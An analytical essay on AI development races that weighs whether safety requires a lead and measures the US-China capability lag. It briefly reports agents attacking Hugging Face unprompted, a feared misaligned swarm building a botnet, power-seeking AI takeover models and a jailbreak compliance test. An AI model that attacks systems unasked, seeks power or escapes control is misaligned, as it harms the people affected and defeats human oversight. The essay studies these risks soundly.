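# Strategic advantage and safety margins in AI development races

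## The claim that AI safety needs a lead

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments of the United States and China each want their own country to lead. Many of the people who build these systems also think the systems could do enormous harm, either by escaping human control or by helping someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. A common view is that a developer can slow down to make its systems safe only if it has a lead, since its rivals may not slow down, and that whoever is ahead must therefore stay ahead. Politicians and executives have drawn very different policies from this view, including export controls on chips, faster construction of data centres and a deliberate slowdown.

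The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. The *leader* is the project or country with the most capable system, and the *follower* is the one behind it. The *lead* is the time the follower needs, at its present pace, to match the leader's current capabilities, usually measured in months. A *race* is a contest in which each developer gains by arriving first and so has reason to trade safety for speed. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Pacing* means advancing capabilities more slowly than one could, so that safety work can keep up.

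### The argument in premises

1. AI systems that could cause a catastrophe are coming soon.
2. Making them safe takes extra time, beyond the time it takes to build them.
3. A developer that takes the extra time falls back relative to its rivals.
4. If it falls behind, a less careful or a hostile rival sets the outcome.
5. So a careful developer must be ahead by at least the extra time it needs.

Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two reasons for believing the first premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which he says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site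 that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He worries, but does not forecast, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

On the second premise, he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. In his view, the same delay would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that now need study. Using them to study those faults would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

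The third premise is mostly a claim about incentives. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press article that The Times of Israel carried in September 2026, reports that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked but describes three obstacles: competition has driven much of their progress, Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. But a developer falls behind only if it slows alone. If its rivals slow by the same amount, they all keep their places and none needs a lead. That is why Amodei's three-step plan starts with outside evaluators in each company and goes on to coordination, first between companies and then between governments.

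The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which combines two fears: that a careless rival might lose control of its systems, and that a hostile rival would be dangerous even if its systems did exactly what it wanted. Amodei holds both fears about China. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) quotes him agreeing with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if they survived those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

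The charge that rivals are careless is weaker than the charge that they are hostile. Amodei himself says that the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The charge of hostility does not depend on who is more careful, and Anthropic bases its case on it in a May 2026 essay on AI leadership in 2028. The company argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms for AI, and because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule.

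Amodei uses this conclusion to limit how much democracies can slow AI development. By Bauschard's account of the essay, they can slow only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Sweta Kumari (2026) reads the essay the same way in *AI slow down*. The limit also implies that democracies can slow by *up to* the full lead without losing first place.

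The conclusion is that a careful developer needs a lead, but the premises don't guarantee that a developer with a lead will use it for safety. The conclusion also comes from people who would like to be in front. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this awkwardness in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks Anthropic has more influence in moving other companies towards safer practice when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

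### An account in months

Whether the argument works in a given case depends on quantities, and it helps to put them in one account. The *allowed delay* is the number of months by which the leader can put off its own progress before the follower draws level. The *required time* is the number of months of extra work that alignment, testing or a defence needs before the next dangerous capability arrives. The difference is the *safety margin*:

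safety margin = allowed delay − required time

If the margin is negative, the lead is too small for the purpose.

In a hypothetical case, a leader is 10 months ahead and stops to work on safety. The follower speeds up by using what the leader has already found, published, sold or failed to protect (*fast-following*), and catches up after 8 months. The allowed delay is therefore 8 months rather than 10. The safety work needs 12 months, so the margin is 8 − 12 = −4 months. The leader can try to hold the follower back, persuade it to slow down as well, or finish the safety work sooner by assigning more people to it. If these fail, the leader must either let the follower catch up or go ahead with four months of safety work undone. It could also have tried to build a longer lead beforehand, but doing so by moving faster would have brought the dangerous capability closer too.

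The amount of progress made in a month also varies. During *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, a 10-month lead may mean a much larger gap in capability than it did before. Waiting carries risk too. The *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A steady hazard of 1 per cent a month gives about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe over a year. Delay makes sense if the work done in the meantime lowers the later hazard by enough to outweigh the risk from other people's systems, and from the leader's existing ones, during the wait.

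Rough figures from the 2026 debate show why the account matters. Amodei asks for a year or two. Kumari, drawing on reporting by Fortune, puts American companies "months ahead" of Chinese ones in performance. If those months come to less than a year, a democracy that slows alone cannot get the time Amodei wants and stay within the limit he sets. He wants rivals to slow together, and he also wants tighter controls on chips and better protection of models. According to Kumari, he believes these controls and protections could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Some of that gain may come too late, because the danger he describes is 6 to 12 months off.

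### Which rival, and which clock

People who say that safety needs a lead often don't say who the lead should be over. There are at least three threats, and a lead over one rival may not help at all against another.

The nearest competitor is a **rival company**. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), observes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. America's lead over China does not help either company slow down, because the other can overtake it. A company's lead lasts until a competitor has an equally good system, and the slower company could lose customers, revenue and influence over how the industry behaves. Amodei thinks that a company in second place keeps some of that influence. If he is right, losing a domestic race matters for safety mainly when the winner is much less careful.

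With a **rival state**, the feared outcome is military or political domination, and matching the leader's best model is only one step towards it. Bauschard points out that someone still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the units. A country may also lead in one capability and trail in another. For example, the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories. The leader's time runs out when the rival can *use* a capability that the leader cannot counter. That could happen well after the rival's models catch up, or, if the rival's industry is stronger, sooner than a comparison of models suggests.

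The remaining threat comes from **people who misuse or steal capabilities** once these spread. A trained model is made up of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and a thief who copies a closed model's weights gets much the same thing. A developer can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. In September 2026, three US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

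For this threat, the relevant period begins when a dangerous capability first appears anywhere and ends when criminals or terrorists can get hold of it. To the extent that followers learn from the leader, a leader that hurries to stay ahead of Beijing also makes this period begin earlier. Policies can conflict in the same way. In May 2026 Bessent said that talks with China should make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Mucahithan Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China*. In September he told a House committee that he wanted more open models, to stop the large American laboratories from capturing their regulators, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Open models may well help competition at home, but as they improve, a lead can do less to keep dangerous capabilities away from everybody else.

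### From Bostrom to the dispute over pacing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the reasoning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. He also described how projects that fear a rival may overtake them will spend less on safety, while a front-runner with a comfortable lead, whoever it is, can take more care.

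Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that democracies must hold the lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he reasons that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. He adds that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." For him, the worst case is a tight race in which democratic and authoritarian projects go through takeoff side by side and each drops its precautions for fear of the other. The lead he describes has to both win the contest and allow time for caution, so using months for one leaves fewer for the other.

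By 2026 the debate had shifted from whether to have a lead to whether to use it to slow down. In a July letter quoted by the Center for American Progress, employees of frontier companies urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. Amodei's essay followed in September, and Romero reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. In a second essay in November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he insisted that developers should slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

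Two replies to Amodei show how much the argument depends on estimates of the lead and of the slowdown that safety requires. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. If the deal failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself. That distinction is fair, because a follower that catches up by copying still has to make further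 advances on its own.

### Lead first, or race as the danger

Senior US officials hold a stronger version of this claim, in which the lead comes before everything else. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, Nayan Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The Straits Times quotes him as saying in September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." When asked the day after Amodei's essay whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

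Amodei treats a lead as time that a country can use for safety. If a country must keep every month of its lead, it cannot delay at all, however far ahead it is. Trump's remark would answer this point if winning made AI safer, but he did not say how it would, and winning does not fix badly aligned systems.

In practice, Bessent is more open to cooperation with China than his slogans suggest, though none of the cooperation he describes requires the United States to give up any of its lead. In May he also treated the lead as a bargaining position, saying China was willing to have wholesome discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed a direct channel for warning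 each other of serious incidents.

Critics at the other end of the debate see the race itself as the main danger. Part of their case is that technology companies benefit from the race narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects the narrative's spread with defence contracts for these companies, such as a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. It also traces the Biden administration's containment policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. However, the race could be real even if companies have a motive to exaggerate it.

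Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects more directly that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey the state that built them. If they escape control, being first protects nobody. Bauschard also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, in order to act before their advantage became lasting. On this view, a longer lead adds a hazard, because what Washington sees as a safety margin may give Beijing a reason to act while it still can.

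Aschenbrenner and the critics agree that a tight race is dangerous. He wants the leader to escape it by getting further ahead, but they doubt that the follower would let that happen without responding. The first Chinese reactions to Amodei's proposal partly support the critics. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American hegemony in the technology. If the follower sees a slowdown as containment, it has little reason to slow down too, and the leader must again take all the time for its safety work out of its own lead.

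## Checking whether safety depends on being ahead

If China treats an American slowdown as containment and keeps developing AI, the United States could lose its lead. Whether losing the lead would be worse than racing depends on what a rival could do with it, and on what could go wrong if the United States raced and won.

### How a lead could become dominance

The main reason to fear a rival's lead is that it could become what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant view in Washington is that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as the most competent people) will gain a "durable, possibly permanent lead".

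In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing but explain how this could happen. During takeoff, AI systems build better AI systems, and because they can be copied, they could come to outnumber human researchers as well as outperform them. Their owner could then use them to develop weapons. Some analysts fear that such systems could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing an impenetrable missile defence.

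The leader's technological advantage could grow even if its lead in months doesn't. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a follower ten months behind would lack technology that used to take about eight years to develop.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions that must hold for the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others. The military gain has to come suddenly, because a gradual gain would let rivals keep up through projects of their own or see the danger in time to interfere. Superintelligence also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. Neither is certain, because building weapons still takes time, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect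 nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a case for leading that needs neither condition, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The company fears an authoritarian government that has the best systems and time to use them. Repressive governments have always needed people to watch and enforce, and AI could do that work instead. A government that controls a model with a new military capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, could field that capability "in weeks, not years". The same model would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would extend to other technologies. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese developer had built it first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used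 it to get further into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also thinks a close race would make everybody less careful, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in 2028. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it says only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern disclosure and misuse, so they are weak evidence about who would do better at controlling a far more capable system. Anthropic also competes with the developers it criticises and would gain from the chip controls it asks for.

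### Attack time, defence time and lag

How far behind is too far? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, approach the question through a comparison of times in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. Their actors are power-seeking AI systems rather than states, but the arithmetic works for states too, on the same assumptions. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the follower. The follower needs some time to prepare a defence, and starts later because it lags behind. The leader can therefore overcome the follower if

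attack time < lag + defence time

The simple version of the model assumes that takeoff takes both sides equally long, so its length does not affect the comparison. In one example, the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, in any unit of time, and the leader almost certainly prevails. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the leader's chance of prevailing is about 0.3 per cent.

The inequality also shows how far a country can fall behind and still be safe. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, a follower can protect itself as long as it is less than 27 days behind. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the follower is in danger however small its lag. Being ahead then matters a great deal, and even the leader can protect itself only if its lead is large enough. For example, if an attack takes 2 months and a defence takes 5, the leader must be more than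 3 months ahead to have its defence ready before the follower's attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little, though the balance may tilt towards defence as investment grows.

A leader that could win will attack only if it expects to gain more than it would by leaving its rival alone, and a failed attack could bring retaliation or loss of trade. In the fuller versions of the model, attacking becomes less attractive when an actor has several rivals to defeat at once or doesn't know whether it is ahead. A state that falls a few weeks behind the leader may therefore be in much less danger than the phrase "losing the race" suggests.

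### What could go wrong for the winner

Bauschard points out that winning the race protects nobody if the winner's AI escapes control. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also imply that it would be harder to control, though they don't estimate how likely loss of control is. A system that can defeat the strongest militaries would also threaten its own country if it escaped. Control methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and an advance sudden enough to leave every rival behind would give researchers very little time to develop new ones.

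Aschenbrenner gives the usual reply, that a leader can spend its spare months on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the leader cares enough to do so, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Their objection is to this particular leader, and a more careful one could still use the time for alignment if it had any left after racing to get ahead.

A large lead may also provoke a preventive attack, as the FP Analytics report warned. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals can steal the leader's research, they keep pace and the lead never becomes decisive. If they can't, they have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories while there is still time, perhaps with a cyberattack or a conventional strike that they hope won't lead to a wider war. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean,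 or if it managed to hide an enormous project. The rivals might also hold off if they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no spare months for safety.

Rendall and colleagues share this worry but give reasons to doubt that an attack would come. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A strike might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. They still think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. The danger would then be greatest just before the lead paid off. (Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage to deter racing in the first place.)

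Even if the winner avoids war and keeps control of its systems, a few people, perhaps in one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a project rushed through in secret would be especially hard to hold to account. Aschenbrenner puts his hope in the US constitutional system, which is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one. But constitutional checks work partly because no official commands overwhelming force, and a decisive advantage would change that. If the leader in the race slowed down and still won, the danger would be the same, though the public would have had more time to set limits.

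Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powerful AI systems to one. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be misaligned, but a large population would include some allies for humanity. They admit that lasting conflict among the systems could endanger people anyway.

Finally, a lead in models need not become a lead in power. Bauschard would ask whether a Chinese advantage helps attack or defence, works reliably outside a benchmark, can beat the other side's countermeasures, and would survive the next model release. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and national security organisations. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the sprint for artificial general intelligence but is in a far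 more precarious position in the other four. A sceptic in a Lowy Institute piece adds that unless the advantage is immediately decisive, America may lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

Anthropic agrees that intelligence "alone is not sufficient", but considers it the most important front because better models drive adoption and sales. Its bad scenario for 2028 fits the sceptics' view better, because American models are still a few months ahead and China gains the advantage by putting slightly weaker models to use faster. A lead in models would have to be much longer than a few months to prevent the outcome Anthropic fears.

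### Racing and slowing compared

All of these arguments change the cost of racing, the cost of slowing down, or both. Four numbers are enough for a simple comparison:

- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the leader races and wins.
- *q* is the chance of catastrophe if it slows down and stays ahead.
- *r* is the chance that it loses the lead by slowing down.
- *h* is the harm of a rival's win as a share of catastrophe, so that 1 means equally bad.

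If the leader races, the expected harm is p. If it slows down, it stays ahead with probability 1 − r and faces a risk of q, or it loses the lead with probability r and suffers h. Slowing is better when

(1 − r)q + rh < p

Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits this formula. In it, the US government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US doesn't, and considers that as bad as losing control. Assuming that holding back carries no other risk, p is 0.1, q is 0, r is 0.2 and h is 1. The expected harm is 0.1 from racing and 0.2 from holding back, so the government races, even though it knows it might destroy humanity. If it considered a Chinese win less than half as bad as losing control, it would hold back.

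The table gives the highest chance of losing the lead (r) at which slowing is still better, for some hypothetical values.

| Harm of a rival's win (h) | Slowing halves a 20% risk (p = 0.20, q = 0.10) | Slowing barely helps (p = 0.20, q = 0.18) | Slowing halves a 50% risk (p = 0.50, q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | any |
| 0.3 | 50% | 17% | any |
| 0.2 | any | any | any |

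If a rival's win is no worse than the risk of racing (h ≤ p), slowing is better however likely the rival is to catch up, as long as it reduces the leader's own risk at all. If a rival's win is as bad as a catastrophe, the leader can accept only a small chance of losing its lead. The middle column should concern supporters of a slowdown, because extra months that researchers can't use well aren't worth much risk.

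The value of h depends partly on p, because a rival that wins may also lose control of its system. If the rival is as careless as a racing leader, h can't be lower than p. Suppose each would run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and domination by a rival that kept control would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Then h is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If slowing would halve the leader's risk, slowing is better only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20 per cent. The danger of uncontrolled AI is therefore a reason both to avoid racing and to avoid letting a careless rival win.

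How bad domination would be compared with extinction is largely a moral question. A government that cares only about its own survival may rate them equally. Katzke and Futerman recall that when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

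The camps described earlier rarely put numbers on these values, but their arguments imply quite different ones. Bessent treats h as close to 1. Trump's remark that winning would help address the risks implies that p is low for the winner, so slowing down would gain little. Amodei also treats h as high, but he thinks an extra year or two could bring q well below p, and that r stays low as long as democracies slow by no more than their lead. He and Bessent could therefore agree completely about China and still disagree about slowing down. Aschenbrenner wants a longer lead so that r will be low when the dangerous period comes. Bauschard mostly questions h, because nobody has shown him how a Chinese lead in models would turn into military domination.

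Katzke and Futerman have a high p in mind, since they count war and the end of liberal democracy among the dangers of racing. Rendall and colleagues also have grounds for a lower r. They see no clear public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though they think it may start if it believes the United States is racing. Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party highly motivated and cites tens of billions of dollars in state spending on AI and chips. Both could be right, because a country can spend heavily on AI without aiming for superintelligence.

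The formula understates the expected harm from racing because it assumes that a leader who races will win. If the leader still has a 5 per cent chance of losing, then with p at 0.20, q at 0.10 and h at 1, the expected harm from racing rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The acceptable chance of losing the lead by slowing rises from 11 to about 16 per cent.

### How the rival's choice changes the odds

The chance of losing the lead also depends on what the follower decides to do. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which both would rather hold back than race, but only if each trusts the other to hold back as well. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other state has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. But people who favour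 racing would dispute the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a lead to this kind of model. Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. Pausing carries no such risk. The paper sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the loss from a catastrophe against it.

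In their winner-takes-all case, both states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If the states are evenly matched, the formulas make a joint pause rational once a catastrophe costs more than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth. A state that expects its rival to race should pause only if the cost is above about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

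If one state has a lead that would win it 88 per cent of contests in which both make the same choice, it should pause even against a racing rival once the cost is above about 1.4. The follower should join the pause only above about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In this model, a lead makes the leader more willing to slow down and the follower less willing. Lowering the stakes also makes states more willing to pause. If a safe loser keeps 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the threshold for evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

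These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, the 1.6 threshold rises to about 2.9. Each state in the model also chooses only once, so neither can react when it sees the other racing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

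A longer lead changes r more directly than it changes the other three numbers in the comparison. A leader that slows by more than its allowed delay is relying on the follower's restraint. If it slows by less, the follower can't catch up whatever it intends, and r is mostly the chance that the leader has misjudged its lead.

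## Measuring the lead

A leader that plans to slow down by less than its lead has to know how long the lead is. Nobody can observe that directly, because the follower has not caught up yet. Analysts usually measure a *lag* instead, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is today. In 2026, their estimates for two Chinese models released about three months apart ranged from six weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they measured.

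### How the lag method works

Measuring a lag requires one scale for old and new models. No single test provides it, because tests that distinguished between the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, explains the statistics, which come from item response theory. In this method, each model has one underlying capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty (the capability needed to score 50 per cent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). Epoch picks the values that best predict all the observed scores, so it can compare two models that were never given the same tests. On the index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March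 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

To find China's lag, Epoch does the following:

1. Take the Chinese model with the highest score on a given day.
2. Find the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal.
3. Count the months between the two days.
4. Repeat for every day and take the average.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. American models had first passed that score five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the American best from about 150 to 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was thus five months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better Chinese model appeared, so a measurement taken just before a release shows a much longer lag than one taken just after it.

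From 2023 to the end of 2025, China's lag averaged seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag dates from the early period, when no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. For open-weight models, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two averages cover many of the same developers, and China's slow start probably raised the seven-month average considerably. The open-weight lag is the most important one for misuse.

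Measuring a lead by looking back gives the same answer as looking forward only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the gap is 9 points, the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower gains 12. The follower is where the leader was 7.2 months ago, but it needs 9 months to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026, the analyst scaling01 estimated by looking back that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Claude Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April. The forward figure is closer to what a leader needs to know, but it is a forecast, and it depends on a score for Mythos that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index.

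### Why 2.7 per cent and several months can both be right

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". As of March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent (1,503 points to 1,464) on the Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Each model gets a rating like a chess player's.

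On a chess-style scale, a 39-point advantage means voters would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The 2.7 per cent gap between the ratings means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing the predicted votes.

Dividing a score gap by the rate at which the leader's score rises converts it into a time gap. The best American rating on the Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points are about five months, so the votes behind Stanford's 2.7 per cent imply a lag much like Epoch's. A government deciding how long it can pause needs this time estimate, though a customer choosing between chatbots may reasonably care about the 56 per cent.

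The same confusion appeared again in October, in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The article reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The gap had been 9 per cent in May. But scores have less room to differ as they approach 100. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's 16.6, so Anthropic's shortfall was about 12 per cent smaller. Neither the 3 per cent figure nor the 12 per cent figure shows how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up.

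### The estimates for 2026

Before July, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came first in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It dropped because American companies had released several new models in those two months.

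Even in July, scaling01's estimate of the lag ranged from about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index to about five on Epoch's. The analyst trusts Epoch's more because Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is. Epoch's index does seem better for measuring general capability, though Artificial Analysis may be a better guide to everyday usefulness.

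The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind leading American models. DeepSeek compared the model with American ones from February and March, which would make the lag one to three months. CAISI also thinks the gap is widening, whereas the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI, as a government agency, may have a political interest in the answer, and DeepSeek may also have an interest in it and chooses which of its own results to publish.

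In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones if tighter rules on renting chips and better protection against distillation hold their developers back. The article puts the measured gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, a figure it attributes to Epoch. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the gap may well have grown. Artificial Analysis now gives the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, but it changed its method in the preceding weeks, so part of the 18-point gap comes from the new tests.

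| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | from January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | about 1.5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | July 2026 | about 5 |
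| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The career-advice group 80,000 Hours estimates a similar lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests, although researchers it cites would expect about 13 months from China's computing power alone. Based on the broad measures, a reasonable estimate is that China's best models in 2026 are five to eight months behind.

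### Corrections to the measured lag

Public scores leave out models that developers haven't released. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Dating the model from February adds those six weeks to America's lead. But Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the lead should be adjusted only by the difference between how long the two sides hold their models back. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the gap. If so, public scores make a leader that tests carefully before release look closer to its follower than it is.

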